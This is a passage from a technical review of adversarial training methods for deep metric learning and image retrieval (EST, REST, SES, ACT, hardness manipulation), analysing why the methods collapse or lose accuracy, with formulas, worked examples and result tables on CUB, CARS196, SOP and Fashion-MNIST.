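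The digit result also weakened when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in 2021. With nearly the same budget, CA+ brought candidates to percentile 6.8. The earlier attack took 30 steps of 0.01, just enough to use the full budget of 0.3, while the later one took 32 slightly larger steps. The 2021 test also used a different network and Euclidean instead of cosine distance. Euclidean models had already proved harder to defend in the 2020 experiments.

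### Misleading gradients

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues traced EST's slow training and poor clean accuracy to two faults, both of which follow from the gradients of the triplet loss. Writing $a$, $p$ and $n$ for the embeddings, an update moves them in these directions whenever the loss is above zero:

$$\text{positive: } \frac{a-p}{\|a-p\|},\qquad \text{negative: } \frac{n-a}{\|n-a\|},\qquad \text{anchor: } \frac{p-a}{\|p-a\|}+\frac{a-n}{\|a-n\|}.$$

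EST shifts all three embeddings, so the anchor may be on the wrong side of the negative when the update pushes the negative away.

An example on a flat plane shows the effect. Each attack shifts an image's embedding by 0.8, and each update moves the positive and the negative by 0.1. We assume that an image's clean embedding moves by the same amount as its altered one, which is plausible for small updates because both come from the same weights.

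| Image | Clean position | Shifted position | Clean position after an update with the shifted anchor | Clean position after an update with the clean anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.00, 0.01) | (−0.20, 0.02) |
| Positive | (0, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0.2) | (0.10, 0.19) | (0.10, 0.18) |
| Negative | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.90, 0) | (1.10, 0) |
| Hardness | −0.80 | 1.01 | −0.70 | −0.97 |

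The clean triplet is easy, since the negative is 0.8 farther from the anchor than the positive is. After the attack, the anchor is at 0.8 on the horizontal axis and the negative is at 0.2, so pushing the negative away from the anchor moves it left, toward the anchor's own class. The update lowers the loss on the altered triplet from 1.21 to 1.01, but it also narrows the clean triplet's gap from 0.80 to 0.70. The shifts can also change direction from one update to the next, and the direction of the errors changes with them.

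### Wasted batches

Training on that triplet was also wasted effort, because the network had already learned it. The shift can also reduce the loss to zero for a triplet whose clean images the network still gets wrong. For example, if the anchor is at (0, 0), the positive at (0.6, 0) and the negative at (0, 0.5), the negative is nearer to the anchor than the positive is, and the loss is 0.3. Shifting each embedding by 0.8, the anchor and the positive to the left and the negative upward, leaves the anchor-positive distance at 0.6 but increases the anchor-negative distance to 1.53. Hardness is then −0.93 and the loss is zero, so the triplet contributes nothing to the update.

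EST can do this because increasing the shift and increasing the triplet loss are different goals. That difference also helps prevent collapse. Zhou and Patel expect EST's triplets to have about the same average hardness as clean ones. This is reasonable for small shifts, but shifts large enough to scatter the embeddings regardless of class would bring average hardness close to zero, as random labels do. EST can therefore still collapse when its attack is strong.

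### Leaving the anchor clean

The Revised EST, or REST, perturbs only the positive and the negative. This could help because the anchor stays at its clean position. In the last column of the example, the update then pushes the negative to the right, away from the anchor's class, and the clean gap widens from 0.80 to 0.97. REST does not remove the fault completely, because a shift can still move the positive or the negative past the anchor.

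In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using a budget of 77/255 for digits and clothing and 8/255 for photographs. Each cell below gives clean R@1, then ERS.

| Dataset | Undefended | EST | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0 / 13.3 | 98.3 / 40.5 | 98.8 / 71.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 / 4.5 | 78.6 / 36.4 | 79.8 / 56.9 |
| CUB | 53.9 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 13.6 / 26.6 |
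| CARS196 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 31.9 / 26.1 |
| SOP | 62.9 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 | 47.2 / 47.2 |

REST had a higher R@1 and ERS on every dataset. Zhou and colleagues took this as confirmation that misleading gradients were the cause. The comparison supports their explanation, but a clean anchor also gives the network an unaltered image in every triplet and reduces the triplet's total perturbation. Either change alone could raise clean accuracy.

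### A larger margin and a direct penalty

A larger margin is a simple remedy for wasted batches because it keeps the loss above zero for more triplets. The wasted triplet above, with a hardness of −0.93, would again contribute to the loss at a margin of 1.0.

The third repair, Suppress the Embedding Shift or SES, trains on clean triplets and adds the largest shift of each image to the loss:

$$L_{\text{SES}}=L(a,p,n)+\sum_{x\in\{a,p,n\}}\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d(x+r,\,x).$$

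SES computes the triplet loss only on clean images, so neither of EST's faults can arise. Zhou and colleagues tried SES on digits with cosine distance in 2020 and found it somewhat more robust than EST. With Euclidean distance, the loss could explode because the attack could cause larger and larger shifts, and reducing the weight of the penalty did not help. The 2021 models keep their embeddings on the unit sphere, where no shift can exceed 2, which probably fixed the problem.

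A network can lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to small changes in the pixels or by bringing all its embeddings closer together. The triplet loss on clean images pushes embeddings apart only until the negative is 0.2 farther away than the positive. A collapsed network, which gives every image the same embedding, has a total loss of 0.2, all of it from the triplet loss. A useful network's total also includes the shifts of three images, so it can be lower only if those shifts average less than 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The formula therefore favors very small shifts, whether or not the network separates the classes well.

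### The comparison on Fashion-MNIST

Zhou and colleagues tested all three repairs on Fashion-MNIST in 2021, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The experiments on photographs from 2020 to 2022 also used small networks, mostly ResNet-18, so the numbers may not hold for much larger models. The shift attack in the table is the ES attack, which uses the same objective as EST's training attack.

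| Training | Clean R@1 | mAP | Embedding shift | TMA similarity | R@1 under shift attack | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.6 | 84.9 | 1.531 | 0.993 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| EST, margin 0.2 | 78.6 | 64.6 | 0.381 | 0.955 | 57.2 | 36.4 |
| EST, margin 0.4 | 81.0 | 64.0 | 0.662 | 0.764 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| EST, margin 0.6 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 0.649 | 0.533 | 60.1 | 52.6 |
| EST, margin 0.8 | 77.1 | 60.7 | 0.434 | 0.232 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
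| EST, margin 1.0 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 0.565 | 0.422 | 45.2 | 53.3 |
| REST, margin 0.2 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 0.360 | 0.701 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| REST, larger margin | 79.6 | 72.8 | 0.369 | 0.246 | 51.3 | 63.3 |
| SES | 71.2 | 56.6 | 0.022 | 0.964 | 51.4 | 59.0 |

Increasing the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 raised EST's ERS by 27.5 points and lowered R@1 by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2020 that the margin made little difference to robustness, but that clearly doesn't hold here. Better use of the batches may explain part of the gain, but a larger margin also spreads the classes out. TMA similarity fell from 0.955 to 0.232, so attacked images were much less similar to unrelated ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of better batch use from that of spreading the classes out.

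REST raised ERS by 20 points over EST, but its top result was correct less often under the shift attack, 51.1 percent of the time compared with 57.2 percent for EST. That attack perturbs the query, and REST never trains on a perturbed anchor. Anti-collapse triplets, explained in the next section, had the highest ERS in the comparison, 67.7, with an R@1 of 79.4.

### Absolute and relative shift

The table shows that embeddings that move less under attack are not always more robust. When the margin went from 0.2 to 0.4, EST's embeddings moved 74 percent farther under attack, yet the share of queries with a correct top result under the same attack rose from 57.2 to 63.1 percent. SES reduced the shift to 0.022, about one seventeenth of EST's 0.381, but kept fewer correct results than EST.

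If every distance between embeddings shrank to a tenth of its size, including the distances that perturbations cause, the embedding shift would shrink equally, but all rankings would stay the same, with or without an attack. Embeddings on the unit sphere can't be rescaled exactly, but a network can come close by crowding them into a small region. Zhou and colleagues warned that a network can reduce the shift by "shrinking" the embedding space in this way, and they suspected that SES did so.

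A fairer measure is the relative shift, the shift divided by the distances that decide the ranking. Which distances matter depends on the attack. Unrelated garments in the SES model were at most about 0.29 apart, as estimated earlier, so its shift was around 8 percent of a typical distance. For EST with the default margin, the figure was at least 56 percent. SES therefore made it much harder to move a random candidate a long way up the list. CA+ brought candidates only to percentile 38.0 against SES, compared with 12.1 against EST.

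The top result depends on much smaller gaps in distance. The shift attack moved embeddings by 0.022 on average and lowered the SES model's R@1 by 19.8 points. For each query that lost a correct top result, the distances from the query to the nearest right garment and to the nearest wrong one must have differed by no more than twice the shift, or about 0.044 for an average shift.

In a more extreme case, an EST model trained on CUB with the Distance sampler had a shift of only 0.013, but CA− moved candidates from the top 1 percent of the ranking to percentile 99.2. TMA similarity was 1.000 and clean R@1 was 6.3, so the model had nearly collapsed. It still had the highest ERS, 20.6, of the EST models that Zhou and colleagues trained on CUB, and nearly half of that score came from the small shift. Some later defenses measure the shift against a frozen model, whose distances cannot shrink during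 training.

### More attack steps, worse retrieval

EST became much less accurate on photographs of birds and cars as its training attack grew stronger. The table combines single-step and 32-step results from 2021 with eight-step results from Zhou and Patel (2022). All results use ResNet-18 with Random triplets, and each cell gives clean R@1, then ERS.

| Dataset | Undefended | 1 step | 8 steps | 32 steps |
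|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 53.9 / 3.8 | 47.7 / 3.5 | 37.1 / 7.9 | 8.5 / 5.3 |
| CARS196 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.3 / 3.4 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 30.7 / 7.3 |
| SOP | 62.9 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 5.8 | 52.7 / 19.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 |

On SOP, accuracy fell but robustness improved somewhat. On CUB, increasing the steps from eight to 32 reduced R@1 from 37.1 to 8.5 and also lowered ERS. The average embedding shift, which EST should reduce, rose from 1.325 to 1.576.

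The number of steps may not be the only cause. Zhou and Patel probably reused the 2021 paper's 32-step figures, since theirs match to the last digit, and the two papers give learning rates that differ by a factor of 100. But R@1 on CUB also fell steeply between the single-step and 32-step runs within the 2021 paper, from 47.7 to 8.5.

Every run lasted 150 epochs (passes through the training images), or roughly 8,000 updates on CUB and 80,000 on SOP, so slow learning could account for some of the difference between datasets. But it cannot account for an R@1 of 8.5, because the ResNet-50 that Roth and colleagues tested without any training on CUB already reached 43.77. EST must have destroyed much of what its network had learned from ImageNet. Misleading gradients would have this effect, and gradients become more misleading as the shift grows.

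The result also depends on the network and the sampler. With 32 steps on CUB, EST reached an R@1 of 18.7 with ResNet-50 and 24.0 with Inception-BN. With ResNet-18 and Softhard triplets, it reached 37.6, though its ERS was still only 14.2.

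## Limiting how hard the adversarial triplets become

Direct min-max training makes triplets as hard as the perturbation budget allows, and models collapse. EST doesn't control hardness. Two later defenses make triplets harder, but only up to a limit. The Anti-Collapse Triplet defense (ACT, 2021) pulls the positive and the negative together until they meet, and hardness manipulation (2022) raises a triplet's hardness to a chosen target.

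### Pulling the positive and the negative together

ACT leaves the anchor clean. Zhou and colleagues perturb the other two images so that their embeddings come as close together as possible:

$$(r_p^*,\,r_n^*)=\arg\min_{\|r_p\|_\infty,\|r_n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d(p+r_p,\;n+r_n).$$

The network then trains on the ordinary triplet loss, with the clean anchor and the two altered images:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(a,p,n)=L\big(a,\;p+r_p^*,\;n+r_n^*\big).$$

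If the attack succeeds completely, the positive and the negative have the same embedding and are equally far from the anchor. Hardness is then 0 and the loss equals the margin, 0.2. The distance between the two embeddings can't fall below zero, so the attack can't reduce it further. Zhou and colleagues concluded that ACT was unlikely to cause collapse, a claim tested at the end of this section.

ACT also avoids both of EST's faults. The update pulls the altered positive toward a clean anchor and pushes the altered negative away from it, so both move in mostly the right directions. When the altered positive and negative coincide, the two forces on the anchor cancel and only the positive and negative move apart. To keep them apart in later rounds, the network has to rely on image features that a small perturbation cannot erase. ACT also doesn't waste batches, because a successful attack gives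 both easy and hard triplets a loss of about 0.2.

An experiment with larger margins supports the second point. Larger margins had raised EST's ERS on Fashion-MNIST by up to 27.5 points, but they raised ACT's by at most one point, from 67.7 to 68.7, at a margin of 0.4. At a margin of 1.0, ACT's ERS fell to 61.3 and its R@1 fell from 79.4 to 77.2. ACT evidently had few idle triplets for a larger margin to recover.

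The choice of triplets mattered much more. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CUB with four samplers and 32 PGD steps. Each cell gives clean R@1, then ERS.

| Sampler | Undefended | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9 / 3.8 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Semihard | 39.7 / 4.8 | 20.3 / 39.4 |
| Softhard | 53.4 / 5.2 | 39.4 / 24.2 |
| Distance | 48.2 / 4.3 | 18.5 / 12.6 |

They explain the ranking by how easily the attack can bring the positive and negative images together. In a Semihard triplet, the two are at similar distances from the anchor, so the attack often succeeds and the network learns more from separating them. In a Softhard triplet, they start farther apart. The explanation is plausible for these two samplers but weak for Distance, whose triplets were among the hardest before training.

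A 2024 slide presentation of *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* describes pulling the positive and the negative together as disastrous for the embeddings. The 26-point drop in R@1 with Random triplets fits that description. The drop with Softhard triplets was 14 points, so the damage depends heavily on which triplets the attack starts from.

### Raising hardness to a chosen target

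Hardness manipulation works on hardness itself. Zhou and Patel start from a triplet with hardness $H$, choose a target $T$, and perturb all three images. Writing $\tilde H$ for the hardness of the perturbed triplet, the attack minimizes

$$O=\big(\max(0,\;T-\tilde H)\big)^2.$$

The maximum makes the objective and its gradient zero once $\tilde H$ passes $T$, so the remaining PGD steps leave the images unchanged. The attack never lowers the hardness of a triplet that is already above the target. The network then trains on the triplet loss of the perturbed images.

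Below the target, each PGD step is the same step that an attack without a limit would take. Differentiating the objective with respect to a perturbation $r$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial O}{\partial r}=2\,(T-\tilde H)\,\frac{\partial \tilde H}{\partial r}.$$

The factor $2(T-\tilde H)$ is a positive number as long as the triplet is below its target. It changes the size of the gradient but not the sign of any component, and PGD uses only the sign:

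$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(-\frac{\partial O}{\partial r}\Big)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial \tilde H}{\partial r}\Big).$$

Wherever the triplet loss is above zero, it equals hardness plus a constant, so its gradient has the same sign as the gradient of hardness. Hardness manipulation is therefore the same as maximizing the loss directly, except that it stops once the triplet reaches the target hardness. This is true because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With an optimizer that also used the gradient's size, the attack would slow down as it approached the target.

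The two attacks do differ on triplets that already satisfy the margin. The loss on these triplets is flat at zero, so an attack on the loss gets no gradient, while an attack on hardness still gets one. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) also chose to increase the raw difference between distances instead of the clipped loss, for networks that recognize a location from a photograph. They did so because a loss clipped at zero would leave the most confidently correct queries unattacked.

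If $T$ equals the triplet's own hardness, the objective is zero from the start and the images stay clean, as in ordinary training. If $T=2$, the attack practically never reaches its target and uses every step to raise the loss, as in min-max training. Between these two extremes, the target can be a constant, a function of the training loss, or the hardness of a second clean triplet, as in the grid of samplers described earlier.

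### One triplet, step by step

A triplet whose positive is 0.70 from the anchor and whose negative is 0.86 away has a hardness of −0.16, close to the average for Random triplets. With a margin of 0.2, its loss is 0.04. The target hardness is −0.1. This example assumes that each PGD step raises hardness by 0.025, though real steps vary in effect.

| PGD steps taken | Hardness | Distance below target | Objective | Triplet loss |
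|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.160 | 0.060 | 0.0036 | 0.040 |
| 1 | −0.135 | 0.035 | 0.0012 | 0.065 |
| 2 | −0.110 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.090 |
| 3 | −0.085 | 0 | 0 | 0.115 |
| 4 to 8 | −0.085 | 0 | 0 | 0.115 |

The third step slightly overshoots the target because PGD changes the pixels by a full 1/255 even when the remaining distance is tiny. The attack doesn't correct the overshoot, and the network trains on a loss of 0.115. With a target of 2, all eight steps would raise the hardness. It would reach +0.04 and the loss would reach 0.24, more than the 0.2 that a collapsed network has on every triplet.

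### Why anti-collapse training needs more steps

Pulling the positive and the negative together is an inefficient way to make a triplet harder. Consider a flat plane with the anchor at (0, 0), the positive at (0.70, 0) and the negative at (0, 0.86), which gives the same distances as before. ACT moves the positive and the negative toward each other, whereas a direct attack on hardness moves the positive away from the anchor and the negative toward it. The table compares the two attacks when each image shifts by the same amount. For simplicity, the direct attack also leaves the anchor in place and has no target.

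| Shift of each image | Hardness after pulling together | Hardness after a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.03 | −0.156 | −0.10 |
| 0.08 | −0.147 | 0.00 |
| 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

To bring this triplet to −0.1, ACT has to shift the images about nine times as far as the direct attack does. As the positive moves toward the negative, it also moves closer to the anchor, which partly offsets the increase in hardness. Most of the increase comes in the second half of the movement, so an attack that runs out of steps leaves the triplet not much harder. Zhou and Patel give the same reason in general terms, writing that ACT learns robust features only if its attack pulls the positive and negative close together.

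They trained a ResNet-18 on CUB with each method, using between 2 and 32 PGD steps. The targets for the hardness-manipulation runs below came from Semihard triplets. Each cell gives clean R@1, then ERS.

| PGD steps | ACT, Random | ACT, Softhard | Hardness manipulation, Random | Hardness manipulation, Softhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.5 / 5.8 | 53.0 / 5.1 | 34.3 / 18.1 | 44.5 / 11.6 |
| 4 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 49.3 / 7.1 | 30.7 / 27.1 | 40.6 / 22.1 |
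| 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 42.8 / 18.7 | 27.0 / 35.1 | 38.4 / 29.6 |
| 16 | 28.6 / 34.7 | 40.5 / 23.7 | 23.8 / 38.0 | 37.4 / 34.8 |
| 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 39.4 / 24.2 | 23.1 / 38.0 | 35.3 / 35.7 |

With two steps, ACT barely improves on the undefended model's ERS of 3.8, while hardness manipulation with Random triplets reaches 18.1. ACT narrows the gap considerably at eight steps. With Random triplets, ACT's ERS drops slightly between 16 and 32 steps, but this is probably not a real effect of adding steps. The 32-step ACT results, like those for EST, probably come from the 2021 paper, which used a much lower learning rate.

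With fewer than eight steps, the attack in this experiment cannot use the whole perturbation budget, so increasing the count from two to eight makes the training perturbations larger as well as better optimized. Steps beyond eight only refine the perturbations, and the gains level off. A single-step version of ACT from 2021 suggests that the size of the perturbation matters most. It reached an ERS of 18.9 on CUB, more than three times the score of the two-step run with the same sampler, probably by using the whole budget in its one step. The different learning rates could also have contributed.

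Hardness manipulation loses more clean accuracy than ACT at each step count, so it is fairer to compare runs with about the same R@1 than runs with the same number of steps. With Softhard triplets, ACT at 16 steps has an R@1 of 40.5 and an ERS of 23.7, while hardness manipulation at four steps has an R@1 of 40.6 and an ERS of 22.1. The balance between accuracy and robustness is nearly the same, but ACT needs 17 passes through the network per update and hardness manipulation needs five. With Random triplets, ACT at eight steps has a higher ERS than hardness manipulation at four steps (31.3 against 27.1) at about the same R@1 (30.6 against 30.7), but it needs almost twice as many passes.

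The main advantage of hardness manipulation in this table is speed. With Softhard triplets it can also reach a higher ERS, up to 35.7, while ACT levels off near 24. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that their method's high R@1 comes largely from Softhard sampling, but add that ACT with the same sampler could not reach the same robustness.

### Raising the target as the loss falls

When the target hardness comes from a second triplet, the attack becomes weak late in training. As the network learns, it pushes the hardness of all clean triplets down toward −0.2, where the loss is zero. The source and target triplets then have nearly the same hardness, so the attack changes little. Zhou and Patel also suspected that strong attacks early in training would keep the network from learning good embeddings. They therefore wanted a target that starts low and rises as training proceeds.

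Their Linear Gradual Adversary (LGA) sets it from the loss $\ell_{t-1}$ of the previous training iteration:

$$T_t=-\gamma\cdot\frac{\min(u,\;\ell_{t-1})}{u}.$$

The constant $u$ scales the loss to between 0 and 1, so the target always lies between −0.2 and 0, the range of Semihard triplets. Zhou and Patel set $u$ equal to the margin, and the formula then reduces to

$$T_t=-\min(\gamma,\;\ell_{t-1}).$$

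If the previous loss is below 0.2, the target is that loss with a minus sign, so the target rises to −0.05 when the loss falls to 0.05. If the loss is 0.2 or more, the target is −0.2 and the attack changes only triplets that already satisfy the margin.

In practice the target seldom rose above −0.1. Zhou and Patel observed that the loss settled around half the margin, and they blamed the difficulty of optimization. The formula itself offers another explanation. An attack that exactly reaches its target produces a loss of $T_t+\gamma$, so

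$$\ell_t=\gamma-\ell_{t-1}.$$

A loss of 0.05 sets the next target to −0.05, which gives a loss of 0.15. That loss lowers the target to −0.15, which brings the loss back to 0.05. The loss averages 0.1, half the margin, and 0.1 is also the only value at which it would stay constant. Triplets that start above the target raise the actual loss and failed attacks lower it, but the schedule itself tends to hold the target near −0.1 instead of raising it steadily toward 0.

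That would make LGA similar to a constant target of −0.1, and their results on CUB are close. Both columns use Softhard triplets and list clean R@1 followed by ERS.

| PGD steps | Constant target of −0.1 | LGA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.5 / 12.4 | 47.5 / 11.7 |
| 4 | 40.0 / 24.7 | 42.7 / 20.8 |
| 8 | 36.8 / 33.8 | 38.0 / 32.4 |
| 16 | 35.2 / 36.8 | 37.0 / 34.5 |
| 32 | 34.7 / 37.0 | 36.5 / 35.9 |

Compared with the constant target, LGA scores one to three points higher on R@1 and one to four points lower on ERS. The constant target with eight steps does about as well as LGA with 16. LGA's clearer advantage is that it crowds the embeddings less. At eight steps, the targeted mismatch attack (TMA) reaches a similarity of 0.567 against the LGA model and 0.668 against the constant-target model.

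Zhou and Patel also tried other schedules with eight steps. One started from the Semihard target and added up to 0.1 as the loss fell. Compared with plain Semihard targets, it raised ERS from 29.6 to 33.8 and lowered R@1 from 38.4 to 36.5. Two others replaced the scaled loss in the LGA formula with its square, which gives harder targets for the same loss, or its square root, which gives easier ones. R@1 was 37.4 and ERS 33.1 with the square; 38.0 and 32.4 with LGA; and 38.7 and 31.7 with the square root. The shape of the schedule seems to matter little, and differences this small could be chance, since each setting has only one reported result.

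Kira and colleagues use a schedule that does not depend on the loss. They train for one epoch without attacks, then raise the perturbation budget from a tenth of its final value to the full value over five epochs. They adopted this schedule because earlier work had found that adversarial fine-tuning at the full budget from the start lowers clean accuracy. The growing budget makes the attack stronger over time, but it does not limit how hard a triplet can become.

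### Keeping the perturbed anchor near the clean one

The triplet loss separates classes but says nothing about the order of images within a class, which some attacks try to change. Hardness manipulation produces a perturbed version $\tilde a$ of each anchor, and Zhou and Patel use it in an extra loss term for intra-class structure:

$$L_{\text{ICS}}=\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(a,\tilde a)-d(a,p)\big).$$

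The term is a triplet loss with a margin of zero that treats the perturbed anchor as the positive and the real positive as the negative. It is zero when the clean anchor is closer to the perturbed anchor than to the real positive. Otherwise it pulls the perturbed anchor back toward the clean one and pushes the real positive away. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 on CUB. ACT never perturbs the anchor, so it cannot use this term.

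If the attack shifts the anchor by 0.8 and the positive is 0.5 away, the term adds 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 to the loss. Raising the margin from zero to 0.2 requires more separation within the class, but on CUB this lowered R@1 from 37.2 to 35.8 and raised ERS by only 0.1.

Zhou and Patel added the term to four versions of hardness manipulation on CUB, all with eight PGD steps. The second column gives clean R@1, and the third gives ERS.

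| Source and target | Without the term | With the term | TMA similarity without | TMA similarity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Semihard | 27.0 / 35.1 | 25.6 / 39.0 | 0.535 | 0.497 |
| Random, LGA | 24.8 / 37.3 | 25.7 / 40.2 | 0.452 | 0.464 |
| Softhard, Semihard | 38.4 / 29.6 | 36.9 / 32.3 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
| Softhard, LGA | 38.0 / 32.4 | 37.2 / 33.5 | 0.567 | 0.806 |

ERS rose in all four cases. For Softhard triplets with LGA, eight of the ten component scores improved. The scores for the four attacks on a chosen candidate's rank added 18.3 points to the total, and the smaller embedding shift added another 14.8. The four scores that depend on the top results gained only 0.9 points together, so the top of the list was hardly safer than before. The targeted mismatch score fell by 23.9 points.

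The term helped most when the training attack was weak. With Softhard triplets and LGA, it added 3.5 points of ERS at two PGD steps and 3.8 at four, but only 0.1 at 32.

Zhou and Patel warn that the term increases the tendency to collapse, which they infer from the higher TMA similarity. A possible reason is that both distances are zero in a collapsed network, so the term is zero and the total loss remains 0.2. In a useful network, the term adds to the loss whenever an attack moves an anchor farther than the distance to its positive. If the network's adversarial triplets have an average loss of 0.1 and the term adds 0.15, the total is 0.25, so collapsing would give a lower loss.

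This does not explain why the similarity rose sharply with Softhard triplets and barely changed with Random ones. The choice of positives may be involved, since Softhard sampling also picks hard positives and the term acts directly on the distance to the positive, but neither the formula nor the experiments show whether it is.

Other ways of using the clean images worked less well. When Zhou and Patel added the ordinary triplet loss on clean triplets, R@1 improved but robustness fell drastically for both ACT and their own method. Combining clean anchors and positives with perturbed negatives had the same effect.

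Kira and colleagues monitor training for collapse. After each validation, they find the ten nearest neighbors of each of 256 fixed images and compare the lists with those from the original network. They stop training if the average overlap falls below 0.15. This check would catch a network that has lost its original ranking, but not one whose embeddings have crowded together while keeping their neighbors in the same order.

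### Whether stopping at the margin prevents collapse

Aiming at a loss equal to the margin is not enough to prevent collapse. Hardness manipulation with a target of 0 aims at exactly this loss, and its run collapsed, as described earlier. ACT aims at the same loss, but with the same network, sampler and number of steps it had an R@1 of 42.8 and showed no sign of crowding, so something else must protect it.

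Zhou and Patel note that the two methods have different objectives and follow different gradients. At least three consequences could matter.

ACT's attack often falls short of its goal, and that shortfall would keep average hardness below zero. In the flat example, ACT has to shift each image by 0.55 to bring hardness to 0, while a direct attack has to shift each by only 0.08. The shortfall probably isn't the whole explanation, because ACT's attack may well succeed almost completely early in training, before the network has any resistance. Against an undefended Softhard model, the targeted mismatch attack brings one image to a similarity of 0.942 with an unrelated one, and ACT can move both images.

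Even complete success has different results in the two methods. Hardness manipulation only ever raises hardness, so every triplet ends at the target or above it. ACT also makes very hard triplets easier. By the triangle inequality, hardness after its attack cannot exceed the distance that remains between the positive and the negative, and that distance shrinks to zero. Take three triplets with hardness −0.16, −0.05 and 0.15:

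| | Hardness after the attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness manipulation with a target of 0 | 0, 0, 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ACT | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| Collapsed network | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

Overshooting raises the first average a little more. A collapsed network therefore has a lower loss than a useful one under hardness manipulation, but the same loss under ACT. Softhard sampling increases the difference because it produces more triplets that start above zero.

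The last difference is that hardness manipulation shifts the anchor, which can misdirect the updates, as it did with EST. ACT's clean anchor makes the updates more reliable and, for the same shift per image, halves the largest possible rise in hardness compared with moving all three images.

Both runs used the same sampler and number of steps, so these cannot explain the different outcomes. Running hardness manipulation with a target of 0 and a clean anchor would separate the effect of the anchor from that of the objective, but neither paper reports such a run. None of ACT's published runs on five datasets, with four samplers and four architectures for photographs, ended in complete collapse, which supports the claim that it rarely collapses. Zhou and colleagues' explanation for this is incomplete, because a loss equal to the margin is safe only if some triplets' losses stay below the margin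 or none rise above it.

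## Choosing which images of the triplet to perturb

An attack on a triplet can perturb one, two or all three of its images. Hardness manipulation perturbs all three, while REST and ACT leave the anchor clean. If a network collapses above a certain hardness, the choice of images also determines how far each embedding moves before the attack reaches that limit.

### Dividing a rise in hardness among the images

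Moving the positive straight away from the anchor by a small distance $\delta$ raises hardness by $\delta$, and moving the negative straight toward the anchor does the same. The anchor is part of both distances, so its effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between its directions to the positive and to the negative. Its best move raises hardness by

$$2\delta\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

Moving the anchor changes hardness by twice the distance it moves if the positive and the negative are on opposite sides of it, but has no effect if both lie in the same direction. The table shows roughly how far each perturbed image has to move to raise hardness by 0.1.

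| Angle at the anchor | Anchor only | Positive and negative | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 90° | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| 60° | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |

*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, by Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), shows that in the 180-degree case, perturbing only the anchor, or only the other two images, doubles the shift per image. It then applies the anchor's angular factor to the positive and the negative as well. This seems to be a mistake, because each of them can always move along its own line to the anchor. At 60 degrees, the angle when all three embeddings are equally far apart, attacking only the anchor moves it three times as far as attacking all three images would.

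This argument applies to a fixed rise in hardness. With no limit on hardness, PGD moves each perturbed image as far as the pixel budget allows, so perturbing all three just makes the triplet harder. Perturbing fewer images therefore helps only if a rule stops the attack at a given hardness.

The attacker's access may also determine which images to perturb. Kira and colleagues perturb only the query because the operator of a place-recognition system builds the database offline and attackers cannot write to it. A seller who edits his own product photographs can change images in the database but not the queries.

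### Perturbing only the positive

Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, perturbed a single image per triplet. They noted that an attack on a classifier can treat each image separately, because the loss on an image depends only on that image and its label. A triplet loss also depends on the other images in the batch, so the worst perturbation for one image depends on how the attack has changed the others. Solving the min-max problem as stated would require perturbing the whole dataset at once, which is impractical and leaves no place for a triplet sampler.

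Panum and colleagues therefore gave each triplet its own attack on one image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,p,n)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(a,\,p+r,\,n)\Big].$$

They chose to perturb the positive because an attack on the negative could bring it very close to the anchor, which can make training unstable. They also proposed a penalty on the largest embedding shift, similar to SES. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) also reports that defenses adapted from classification work poorly for metric learning, though it studies systems that cluster the embeddings.

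They trained a ResNet-50 with 128-dimensional embeddings on CUB, CARS196, SOP and VisualPhish, a collection of 10,558 screenshots of genuine websites and phishing copies. The training attack started from a random point within the budget and took a single gradient step. They used both the triplet loss and the contrastive loss. For a pair of images from the same class, the contrastive loss is their distance, and for a pair from different classes, it is the amount by which their distance falls short of 1.0.

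The test attack used five steps of PGD to push each image away from its nearest neighbor of the same class. Its budget was 0.01 (about 2.6/255), roughly a third of the usual budget. Each cell gives R@1 on clean images, then R@1 under attack.

| Dataset | Contrastive, undefended | Contrastive, defended | Triplet, undefended | Triplet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 59.1 / 3.9 | 58.2 / 20.3 | 59.3 / 4.0 | 53.4 / 16.9 |
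| CARS196 | 74.0 / 1.4 | 72.1 / 35.7 | 74.0 / 0.7 | 71.9 / 36.2 |
| SOP | 71.8 / 0.7 | 66.7 / 53.6 | 69.6 / 0.2 | 64.0 / 39.3 |
| VisualPhish | 78.2 / 35.7 | 76.8 / 56.7 | 81.9 / 20.8 | 79.1 / 54.7 |

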